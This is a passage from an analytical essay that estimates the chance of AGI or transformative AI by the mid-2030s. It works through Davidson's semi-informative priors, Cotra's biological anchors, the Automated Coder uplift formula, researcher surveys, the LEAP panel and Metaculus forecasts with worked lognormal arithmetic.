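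Humbali falls back on the claim that a median of 30 years is about as uncertain as anyone could be, because a later median would mean saying that AGI probably won't arrive within 30 years, and an earlier one would mean saying that it probably will. The same reasoning would support any median. Someone could defend a ten-year median in the same words, and would be exactly as undecided about the next ten years as Humbali is about the next thirty.

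By the rule for fixed medians, Yudkowsky is right that doubt need not move the median. Humbali is partly right too, because a right-skewed forecast has more room for doubt on the late side. As a lognormal with a five-year median widens from σ = 0.5 to σ = 1.5, the average arrival date moves from under 6 years away to about 15, and the chance of arrival within ten years falls from 92% to 68%. Humbali would have been right if he had claimed only that wider uncertainty should make people with very early medians less confident of arrival in the coming decade. But by the same arithmetic, it should make people with 30-year medians more confident of arrival in that decade, which he doesn't consider.

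The width of Yudkowsky's distribution would have had little effect on his chance of arrival within ten years. He declined to name a median but acknowledged that his behaviour implied one well before 2050. *Biological Anchors* notes that he had given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. The year 2030 was about nine years away when he wrote the dialogue. A lognormal distribution with a nine-year median gives a 58% chance of arrival within ten years when σ is 0.5 and 53% when σ is 1.5.

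Humbali then makes a better argument. Yudkowsky says that his forecast already allows for errors in both directions. Humbali replies that this still treats the model behind the forecast as certain, and that Yudkowsky should give some weight to other people's models. This is the mixture argument, and it does not depend on entropy. Someone who gave AGI a 55% chance within ten years, and then put 20% weight on a forecast of 9%, would lower their estimate to about 46%. The estimate falls only because the other forecast is lower. If that forecast had been 90%, the estimate would have risen to 62%.

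Yudkowsky asks why he should move his estimate towards Open Philanthropy's, and not towards that of the person in the street or of people who held strong views before the organisation existed. Humbali answers that one should move towards the views of people like the ones Humbali spends time with, which Yudkowsky presents as peer pressure with a mathematical excuse. Yudkowsky also insists that reading Cotra's report did not change his estimate, because he had rejected its reasoning. His argument does not support going that far. Good reasons to think a forecast mistaken justify giving it little weight, but giving it none requires certainty that its reasoning is worthless and its date is no better than a random guess.

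Yudkowsky does make one adjustment for his own fallibility. He moves his timelines a little later because he has noticed that events take longer than he expects. This differs from Humbali's general doubt because he has a record of erring in one direction.

Humbali is a caricature, and the dialogue says that Open Philanthropy did not argue as he does. Yudkowsky wrote the character after meeting someone in the effective altruism movement who was puzzled, even offended, that Yudkowsky had not moved towards the organisation's view.

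### Keeping the wrong centre

Yudkowsky's more serious complaint is about the centre of the forecast. Earlier in the dialogue, Humbali wants to keep a doubtful estimate as the median and draw wider intervals around it, arguing that an unknown error could lie on either side. Yudkowsky replies that if the method behind the estimate is unsound, the forecaster should discard the estimate, because wider intervals don't fix it.

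His example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* he presents as forecasting human-level AI for about 2010. Moravec had estimated how much computing power a brain uses and when machines would match it. Several commenters called this reading of the book unfair, pointing out that Moravec expected a ten-million-dollar supercomputer to reach that level before 2010 but a thousand-dollar personal computer to do so only by 2030. One commenter read him as forecasting the large effects of AI for sometime between those dates.

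The date is a useful illustration even if Moravec never held it as a median. A lognormal distribution starting in 1988 with a median of 2010 gives a 6% chance of arrival by 1998 at σ = 0.5, 22% at σ = 1 and 30% at σ = 1.5. A cautious critic who thought Moravec far too precise, and so widened σ from 0.5 to 1.5, would have raised the chance of human-level AI within ten years fivefold. If the critic's objection was instead that nobody in 1988 knew how to turn that much computing power into intelligence, that would be a reason to move the whole forecast later or discard it.

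Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra's report with anticipating the current boom and getting most of its disputed assumptions right. But it says that her timeline, centred on the 2050s, no longer seems plausible and that most discussion now ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Someone who had followed Humbali's advice would therefore have moved towards a date that most forecasters have since abandoned. Transformative AI has not arrived, however, so this shows how opinion has changed but not yet who was right.

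### Deferring to people on both sides

When Ryan Greenblatt defers to other people, his forecast widens and its median moves later, but the probability he gives to very early arrival also rises. Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worried about deference cascades in a comment on Ord's essay. He is not the most extreme of those who expect AI soon, and in November 2025 he argued that Anthropic's official forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 was unlikely to come true.

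A lognormal can reproduce all three of these changes, although they can look contradictory. His unadjusted forecast for the full automation of AI research gives 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. A lognormal with a median of five years and σ of about 1.03 fits these figures and implies 6% within one year and 75% within ten. He did not publish the adjusted figures, but if deferring to others moved the median to six years and σ to 1.3, the one-year chance would rise to 8% and the ten-year chance would fall to 65%. The adjusted forecast would give a higher chance of arrival within any period shorter than about two and a half years, and a lower chance within any longer period.

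Deferring to others can raise Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of very early arrival only if some of them consider it more likely than he does, because an average never exceeds its largest member. His adjustment therefore implies that he gives weight to people with shorter timelines than his as well as people with longer ones. Someone who deferred only to forecasters with longer timelines would lower their chance of early arrival too, even as their distribution grew wider.

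Giving weight to someone else's forecast can raise or lower a person's ten-year figure, depending on their initial forecast. A sceptic with a 30-year median and σ = 0.5 puts the ten-year chance at about 1%, which rises to 16% if the sceptic gives Greenblatt's unadjusted forecast 20% weight. If Greenblatt gave the sceptic's forecast the same weight, his figure would fall from 75% to 60%, still almost four times the sceptic's. The two figures would be for somewhat different events, though, since AI could automate its own research some time before it transformed the world.

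## What does the record of AI research so far imply on its own?

Ignorance alone doesn't determine the probability of transformative AI within ten years, but a forecaster can also use the history of AI research. Researchers have been trying to build a general intelligence since about 1956, when the Dartmouth conference launched the field. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) asks what someone should believe if they went into isolation that year and then received only annual reports of how much research and computing had gone into AI, and that AGI had not arrived. Because this person knows nothing about chess programs, language models or expert opinion, the answer is a prior that a forecaster can update on other evidence.

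Davidson counts programs as AGI only if they meet the usual definition and cost no more than a human would for the same work. The San Diego scholars who think AGI is already here use a looser standard, under which the run of failures to build it has ended. Davidson chose 2036 as his deadline partly so he could compare his estimate with Karnofsky's figure of at least 10%.

### Laplace's rule of succession

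The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely a sunrise tomorrow should seem to someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the last N days. The share of past days with a sunrise is 100%, but if N is three, that does not justify certainty about a fourth.

Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that before the first day all values of that chance between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Each sunrise then makes the high values more credible. After N sunrises in a row, the chance of another is:

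(N + 1) ÷ (N + 2)

After three sunrises, that gives 4/5, the same as if the observer had seen two extra days beforehand, one with a sunrise and one without, and taken the share of days with a sunrise.

For AGI, each year of research is a trial, and a year without AGI is a failure. Davidson counted 64 failures by the end of 2020, so Laplace's rule gave a 1/66 chance of success in 2021. The chance of failure in every year from 2021 through 2036 was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. That leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

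Davidson rejects this figure because the rule is too optimistic about 1956. Before any trials, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within the first ten, which defies common sense for an ambitious research project. This excessive optimism carries over to 2020 because only the run of failures lowers the rule's estimate. Davidson compares this reasoning to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about one more month, which ignores the fact that most buildings last far longer.

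The rule's result also depends on how long a trial lasts. If a trial is two years instead of one, the chance of AGI within the first decade falls from 91% to 83%, and if it is a month, the chance rises to 99%. This dependence fades as failures accumulate. Given no AGI by 2020, monthly and yearly trials both give about a 20% chance of it by 2036. The choice of prior still matters, though. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for a person with no information, puts more weight on chances near 0 and near 1, and it gives 11%.

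### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's way of learning from failures but lets the forecaster choose four inputs.

The most important is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year, which expresses how hard AGI looked before anyone had tried to build it. Davidson favours values between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300. He reached this range by comparing AGI with four kinds of achievement:

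- Ambitious technologies that an established scientific field set out to build. His 11 historical examples took a median of 75 years, but the list contains only successes, so he corrects for that and suggests 1/300, or a 25% chance within a century.
- Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. If there are ten and he expects fewer than half a success per decade between them, the figure for each should be below 1/100.
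- Past inventions that transformed work and society. There have been perhaps two, which suggests a figure below 1/130.
- Notable mathematical conjectures, of which about 1 in 170 unsolved cases falls in a given year. The data here are the best of the four, but Davidson considers the comparison the least relevant.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) mistakenly gives Tom Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, which is actually his estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would have made that estimate about 15%.

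The number of virtual successes determines how quickly the forecaster learns from failure. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads on the first toss, but ten tails in a row should change our opinion of only the second coin. Many virtual successes correspond to the fair coin, and few to the unknown one. Laplace's rule uses one. If the first-trial probability is 1/k and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success after n failures is:

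1 ÷ (k + n/v)

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years pass without success. The annual chance then falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/105 with ten, and 1/600 with a tenth of one. Davidson thinks the estimate responds too little to the evidence with ten and too much with a tenth. He prefers between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

The start of the regime is the date from which failures to build AGI count as evidence. Davidson mostly uses 1956 but also considers 2000, around when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a human brain may use. A later start leaves fewer failures to count, so it raises the forecast. One could instead start in 5000 BC, on the view that people have been trying to automate work since then. This cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2% if an ancient year counts as much as a modern one. Weighting each year by population,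 economic growth or technological progress makes the seven millennia before 1956 equivalent to between 139 and 220 modern years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast then falls only from 4% to about 3%.

The last input is what counts as a trial: a year, as above, or a given increase in the research or computing that has gone into AI.

### The formula for one virtual success

With one virtual success, the model reduces to a formula that anyone can check by hand. A first-trial probability of 1/k means one virtual success among k virtual trials, so there are k − 1 virtual failures. After n real failures, the chance of failing again next year is (k + n − 1) ÷ (k + n). The chance of failing the year after that is (k + n) ÷ (k + n + 1), and so on. When we multiply these fractions over m years, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving (k − 1 + n) ÷ (k − 1 + n +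 m). The chance of at least one success is therefore:

P = m ÷ (k − 1 + n + m)

For Davidson's best guess, k is 300, n is 64 and m is 16, so P is 16/379, or 4.2%, which matches his result. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures, with ten years left until the deadline, so P will be 10/379, or about 3%.

| First-trial probability | Years for a 50% chance, as seen in 1956 | AGI by 2036, as seen at the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, as seen at the end of 2026 |
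|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 49 | 12% | 8% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 9% | 6% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 4% | 3% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3,000 | 2,999 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The forecasts in the last column are lower almost entirely because the deadline is closer. Six more years without AGI are only weak evidence to anyone who already expected it to take a long time. With k at 300, the chance of success within the next ten years was 2.7% at the end of 2020 and will be 2.6% at the end of 2026. Even under Laplace's rule, it falls only from 13% to 12%.

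A forecaster who is unsure about k can average several values, but the weights should change as the years pass. Davidson's example starts with equal weights on 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. A person who believed 1/10 would have been surprised to reach 2020 without AGI, so by then that value has 7% of the weight, against 36% for 1/100 and 56% for 1/1,000. The combined chance by 2036 is 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights had stayed equal. Likewise, in a mixture of experts' forecasts, those that predicted transformative AI by now should lose weight.

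### Counting research and computing instead of years

Counting trials in calendar years gives 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. Total research in the United States grew by an average of 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, which he takes as the normal pace behind his calendar-year figures. He estimates from the number of published papers that AI research grows by about 11% a year. At that rate each calendar year contains about two and a half years of normal progress, so the 64 failures become 159 and the 16 years still to come become 40. The formula then gives 40 ÷ (299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

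His third kind of trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run, the process of building a model from data. Davidson assumed that the price of computing would fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036, and that spending on the largest run would reach between $100 million and $100 billion. He then averaged four ways of turning this growth into a probability, which gave 15%. One assumes that AGI is impossible with less than 10²¹ operations, roughly what a human brain performs in two weeks, and that there is a 50% chance of reaching it with 10⁴¹, an estimate of all the computation in the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors. Another relates computing to research effort, a third relates it to the computation in a human lifetime, and the last spreads probability evenly between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ operations on a logarithmic scale.

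| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

These figures are Davidson's estimates, as of 2020, of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036. The computing row's last column counts from the year when a brain's worth of computation first became affordable. His overall estimate of 8% gives an initial weight of 30% to each kind of trial and 10% to AGI being impossible. More sceptical and more optimistic choices give 1% and 18%. All three forecasts have very long tails, and the central one reaches only 20% by 2100.

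### What growth since 2020 does to the figures

If total research has kept growing by 11% a year and continues to do so, the research-based chance falls from 8% to 5%, in proportion to the time left. If the total instead grew by 20% a year from 2020 to 2026, the chance is still about 5% with a return to 11% growth and 8% with continued 20% growth. Future growth matters more because it adds chances to succeed, while the failures added by past growth are few compared with the number already in the formula.

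The same is true of computing. Davidson's figures start from OpenAI's GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. For illustration, suppose the largest training run has since grown a thousandfold without producing AGI, and that it grows another thousandfold by 2036. The evolutionary method counts from 10²¹ operations and has a median of 20 factors of ten. The record now contains 5.5 of those factors, and three more would come by 2036, so the formula gives 3 ÷ (20 + 5.5 + 3), or 11%. Repeating this for Davidson's other three methods and averaging all four results gives about 10%, down from his 15%. If the largest run grows only tenfold by 2036, the average is 3%, and if it grows 100,000-fold, it is 16%. Assuming ten times as much growth before 2026 changes none of these averages by more than about one percentage point.

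On these assumptions, the central figures for the ten years from the end of 2026 are about 3% for calendar years, 5% for research and 10% for computing. Weighting them equally gives 6%, or about 5% after allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible. In a similar calculation made in advance, Davidson found that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%.

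A forecaster who relied only on the record of AI research would therefore put the chance near 5%. That is about half of Karnofsky's original lower bound and far below Ord's forecast, although both of those figures are for transformative AI, which is not exactly the same as AGI.

### Does a figure below 5% require an expectation of centuries?

Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it won't arrive by 2036. He argues that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by then below about 5% must be relying mainly on a low first-trial probability, meaning that before AI research began they would have expected AGI to take hundreds or thousands of years.

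In the basic model, this was correct when he wrote it. A 5% chance as seen at the end of 2020 corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/241, and so to a median of 240 years from 1956. As seen at the end of 2026, a 5% chance corresponds to a median of only 120 years. A sceptic who puts the chance at 1% still needs a median of more than 900 years.

Other inputs can also produce low figures. With a tenth of a virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 2.0% as of 2020. This figure is low mostly because of the failures, which cut the annual chance from 1/100 to 1/740. But these inputs also imply an extreme expectation about how long AGI would take. They treat AGI as either fairly easy or extraordinarily hard, and the median wait as of 1956 is nearly 10,000 years. Davidson's claim holds here if we judge expectations by the median, but not if we judge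 them by the chance of success in the first year.

A forecaster who starts the regime early is a better counterexample. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 and a count that begins in 5000 BC, with earlier years weighted less because progress was slower, Davidson's figures are between 4% and 5%. This forecaster thought that a century of modern effort would probably be enough, and became pessimistic because the effort had already failed for longer than that. Similarly, someone who starts in 1956 with a first-trial probability of 1/100 but gives a 20% chance that AGI is impossible would get about 4% at the end of 2026.

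The lowest figures come from assuming that AGI requires solving several separate problems. Suppose three independent problems remain, each with the 20% chance of being solved by 2036 that Laplace's rule gave in 2020. The chance of solving all three by then is 0.8%. If all three are still unsolved at the end of 2026, it falls to 0.2%. Even very optimistic initial assumptions can lead to these figures, since Laplace's rule gives an even chance of solving all three problems within about four years of the start of research.

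This example shows that a low figure need not imply an expectation of centuries, but it needs two further assumptions. First, the forecaster must know that three problems remain. The isolated observer cannot know this, and Davidson allows that evidence about the distance to AGI could justify a very low figure. Second, the problems must be independent, so that quick progress on one gives no reason to expect quick progress on another. If researchers had already solved 997 of 1,000 problems, those successes would not change the model's forecast for the last three. AI researchers often find that one method works on many problems, so full independence is hard to believe.

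### Is the first-trial probability anything more than intuition?

Davidson's 8% depends mainly on the first-trial probability, which no one can measure. He describes all four of his comparisons as fairly weak and says that a reasonable person could choose a value at least three times higher or lower. He also sets the weights on the different kinds of trial by intuition. Trusting his mathematics is therefore not enough reason to accept the result. *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens with a general complaint about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions and make readers dig for them.

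Davidson replies that the consequences of an extreme choice help to rule it out. A value below 1/3,000 gives a serious scientific field about a 3% chance or less of achieving one of its central aims in a century. A person who chose 1/10 and initially gave a 20% chance that AGI is impossible would have raised that chance to 67% by 2020, which is a lot to conclude from 64 years of failure. These checks leave a wide range, and people who disagree about what is plausible will still disagree about the number. But the checks help show where the disagreement lies, since a person who says 1% by 2036 can be asked to defend the expectation of nine centuries that normally comes with it.

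A harder problem is that the method relies on hindsight. Davidson admits that his isolated observer needs to be told that AI would become a large and lasting field. Someone in 1956 could not have known this, and might reasonably have taken AI for a passing fashion. The method also has no track record. Davidson proposed testing it on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but left that work for others.

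### What is a "first trial"?

The model gives 1957 a higher chance of AGI than any later year, which seems odd because nobody could have built AGI then. Its repeated trials with a constant chance of success are also more like rolls of a die than like research, which builds on earlier work.

A forecaster can choose the first-trial probability by asking how likely AGI was within the first 50 or 100 years of effort, rather than within the first year. The answer doesn't depend on whether a trial lasts a year or a month. Under one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 implies that the median time to AGI was 299 years of effort.

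Davidson also tested models in which early success is very unlikely. In one, AGI requires several independent achievements, and in another researchers must complete them in order. He gave these models the same chance of success within the first century as the simple model. After several decades, their annual chances of success are within a factor of two of the simple model's. For a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% in the simple model to 5.4% with two required achievements and 6.9% with 100. Because the chance for the whole century is fixed, making success less likely in the early decades makes it more likely later.

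The agreement depends on the forecaster knowing only that at least one achievement is missing. Without that restriction, the three-problem example applies and the chance can fall below 1%. The oddity of the first trial is therefore a minor fault in the model. A much more serious fault is that the model deliberately leaves out how much work remains.

Davidson's model doesn't account for what AI systems can do. He thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems of 2021 were plainly far from AGI. He also noted that surveys of AI researchers gave higher probabilities than his model for the coming decades, and that someone who trusted the surveys should raise their estimate. Anyone who thinks AI has come much closer to AGI since then has reason to go above 5%, based on what the systems can do rather than how many years researchers have spent on them.

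## What chance do current models, surveys and forecasting panels give for the mid-2030s?

Based only on the record of AI research, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 5%. People who also consider what AI systems can already do give estimates from about 10% to 90%. They don't all forecast the same event, and each of their methods has a weakness that can change the estimate substantially.

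### Computing power as the yardstick

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as the biological-anchors model, used the fairly regular fall in the price of computing to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI. It considered a model the size of a human brain, trained to do the hardest tasks that people do. Cotra's dates for a 10% and a 50% chance were 2031 and 2052. A lognormal curve that starts in 2020 and passes through those points gives about 20% by the end of 2036, whereas Karnofsky's summary gave only "more than 10%".

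Epoch AI's Direct Approach model (2023) has a similar structure, but it estimates the computation needed from scaling laws, the measured relationships between the computing power used in training and a model's performance. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports that Epoch's default settings, which extend historical trends, give a median date of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70% chance of it by 2050. Epoch did not present this result as its staff's considered opinion.

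Both models need inputs that nobody can observe yet, such as how much a company will spend on one training run in 2040. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament for 169 forecasters, including 80 superforecasters, who had very accurate records in earlier contests. Replacing some of Cotra's inputs with the superforecasters' answers, while keeping her estimate of the required computation, lowers her model's chance of transformative AI by 2050 from nearly 50% to about 20%. The equations don't change, so the whole difference comes from the different guesses used as inputs.

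### Extrapolating AI's help with programming

The AI Futures Project forecasts a narrower event, the Automated Coder, which is AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. Its original model estimated how capable such an AI must be from METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that AI can complete, but no one knows what time horizon is enough. In August 2026 the group added two other measures, the annual revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The group trusts coding uplift most.

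Each yardstick sets the level of ability that an Automated Coder needs. The model then uses the growth of computing power and research staff to project when AI will reach that level, with a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. Its forecasts have a long tail of late dates partly because the AI Futures Project expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years.

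The group also published a simpler version of the uplift method, which reduces to one formula:

months until the Automated Coder = d × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide, and d is the number of months in which the uplift's excess over 1 doubles. The formula subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help. Kokotajlo's median guesses are 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for d. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

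The evidence for these guesses is thin. METR measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 in one study, but thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees put their own average uplift at 4 in April 2026, and Kokotajlo accepts that they probably overestimate it. Their surveys imply that the excess over 1 doubles every two to three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt believe the true figure is longer than the surveys imply.

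The formula puts the Automated Coder before 2036 even with some pessimistic inputs. If today's uplift is only 1.04, it gives spring 2030. If uplift also takes ten months to double, it gives the beginning of 2034. With Kokotajlo's other two guesses unchanged, the doubling time would have to be about 29 months, nearly six times his estimate, to push the date past 2036. Sceptics therefore have a stronger case against the assumption that uplift will grow exponentially until it reaches 20 than against any single input.

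One reader of the update asked how a speed-up, however large, could show that a company would be willing to dismiss its programmers. If people still do one essential part of the work, output could stop without them. The full model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. The group finds it unrealistic that people would stay better at some important task forever. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that AI will catch up within ten years.

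The model gives a 70% chance that the Automated Coder arrives by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, one of its authors, considers this too confident and lowers the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland also moves his forecast later than the model's to allow for unnoticed mistakes. All these figures assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. A 20% chance that laws or company decisions hold the Automated Coder back beyond 2036 would cut Halstead's 80% to 64%.

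An Automated Coder would not necessarily transform the world, and forecasting what comes after it is more speculative. Halstead gives equal probability to four limits on the delay between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks: two years, five years, ten years and no limit. If those limits are independent of when the Automated Coder arrives, his method gives at least a 35% chance of expert-level AI by January 2037. His full forecast could be much higher, because many of the simulated delays will be shorter than the limit.

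Other forecasters are less sure that AI will greatly speed up its own development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely AI was, within the next few years, to make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Even then, they thought such a speed-up unlikely, whereas the AI Futures Project would expect one.

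### Asking AI researchers

AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey of researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press article, the respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and of the automation of every occupation by 2098. The 56-year gap is down from 69 years in the previous round, but AI Impacts still can't fully explain it.

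The article gives no figure for 2036, but the previous round of the survey allows an estimate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers. If the newer answers are spread in the same proportions around their own, earlier median, the chance of high-level machine intelligence by the end of 2036 is about 39%. The same calculation for occupations gives about 11%.

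Analysts have usually presented the higher curve. In the older survey that Karnofsky used, only a minority of respondents saw the wording that produced the much later dates. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations, and a simple average of the two gives 25% by 2036. Averaging is reasonable when nobody understands why the answers differ, but it gives equal weight to a question that respondents may have misread.

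AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in such venues. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may also attract people who are optimistic about the field. Grace, who has led all four rounds, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

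Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a newer poll, in which the online publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in early October 2026. Of these, 22% said that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Together they make up about 66% of respondents, but that doesn't mean a 66% chance of AGI by 2031. If those respondents were each 55% sure and everyone else gave it a 10% chance, the average probability would be about 40%. The poll was also small, its definition of AGI requires only the level of a well-trained person over a wide range of intellectual tasks, and over half of the respondents thought that reaching AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

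### A panel with a late median

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions the same people repeatedly so that the institute can later score their accuracy. Its members include AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy research, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a round held in April and May 2026.

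The panellists forecast when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. If it does come by then, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047 on the same condition.

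Newspapers are likely to report the date 2050, but that date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree on AGI this century. Multiplying each conditional figure by 0.8 gives the overall chance:

- 0.8 × 25% = 20% by 2039
- 0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050
- 0.8 × 75% = 60% by 2065

The overall median is therefore about 2057. The chance by the end of 2036 must be below 20%, but the published dates don't determine it exactly. A lognormal curve through the 25% and 50% dates gives 13%, and other reasonable curves give between 9% and 15%. For the superforecasters, a curve of the same width gives about 17%. These results are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions, which may come from different people. They still show that a panel whose median is three decades away gives AGI roughly a one-in-eight chance within about ten years.

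Even a 13% chance by 2036 may be too low as an average of the experts' views. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people. For example, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. If the quartiles for AGI describe a typical panellist, and the disagreement about dates is as large as that person's uncertainty, averaging all the panellists' distributions would give a wider curve, with σ near 1.3 instead of 0.9, and raise the chance by 2036 from 13% to about 20%. This is only a rough estimate, because the half-and-half split is an average over other questions.

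In the same round, panellists answered a question closer to the definition of transformative AI. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI would rank with technologies of the millennium, such as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would rank higher still, with the rise of humans. Together, that is a 35% chance of an impact at least as large as agriculture's by 2040. Superforecasters gave about 32%.

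Oddly, panellists gave this a higher chance than AGI, which gets about 20% by 2039. The difference is partly due to averaging, because a few very high answers raise an average much more than a median. An AI might also change the world before it outperforms professionals in every occupation, or before most panellists agree that it does. LEAP's date for AGI is therefore not the panel's date for transformation.

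### The dispute over the panel's scenarios

For the panel's earlier forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. It reported in 2025 that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, in which AI would, for example, outcompete any human software engineer and do years of research in days or weeks. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the question had actually asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the progress made. The post also argued that even the slowest scenario was nearly AGI, so people who expected less progress had no suitable option.

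The blogger titotal explains why the wording matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. If an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't, the expert should answer 36%, because 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 is about 36. Under the same assumptions, an expert who answers 23% gives rapid progress only about a 4% chance. Nobody knows how many respondents reasoned this way. One superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question, and others may have simply given their own probability of rapid progress.

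The institute corrected the wording in its white paper. According to a critic who commented on its forum post *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected the wording there too. Its researchers defended the design by arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas the institute can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. They also said that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings. Both points are fair, but we still don't know what the experts thought about rapid progress, so the 23% is poor evidence for any ten-year probability.

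The 2026 question about AGI avoids confusing shares with probabilities, since it asks for the chance that more than half the panel will agree that AGI has arrived. The forecast still depends on the panel's judgement, and a cautious panel might take years to recognise AGI, which would make the forecast date later than AGI's actual arrival. In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute also describes the AGI milestone as AI that outperforms top humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

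### Crowds and single forecasters

Metaculus pools its users' forecasts, so individual errors partly cancel out. As of late July 2026, the median forecasts on its AGI questions were August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032 for the stronger question, each with 1,800 to 1,900 forecasters. A lognormal with the October 2032 median and a σ between 1 and 1.5 gives roughly a two-in-three chance by the end of 2036. Pooling can't correct an error that most forecasters share, or fix the questions' conditions, which leave out long projects but require a robot to assemble a model car.

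In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. That implies about 55% by the end of 2036. He also gives a 25% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than three years after AGI, and a 50% chance that it will take less than ten. If the two sets of estimates are independent, there is only about a 20% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs by the end of 2036. Most of the difference comes from the time that companies and regulators need to put a capable system to work.

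### The forecasts side by side

In the last column, "stated" marks a figure that the source published, and "derived" marks one calculated from its published dates.

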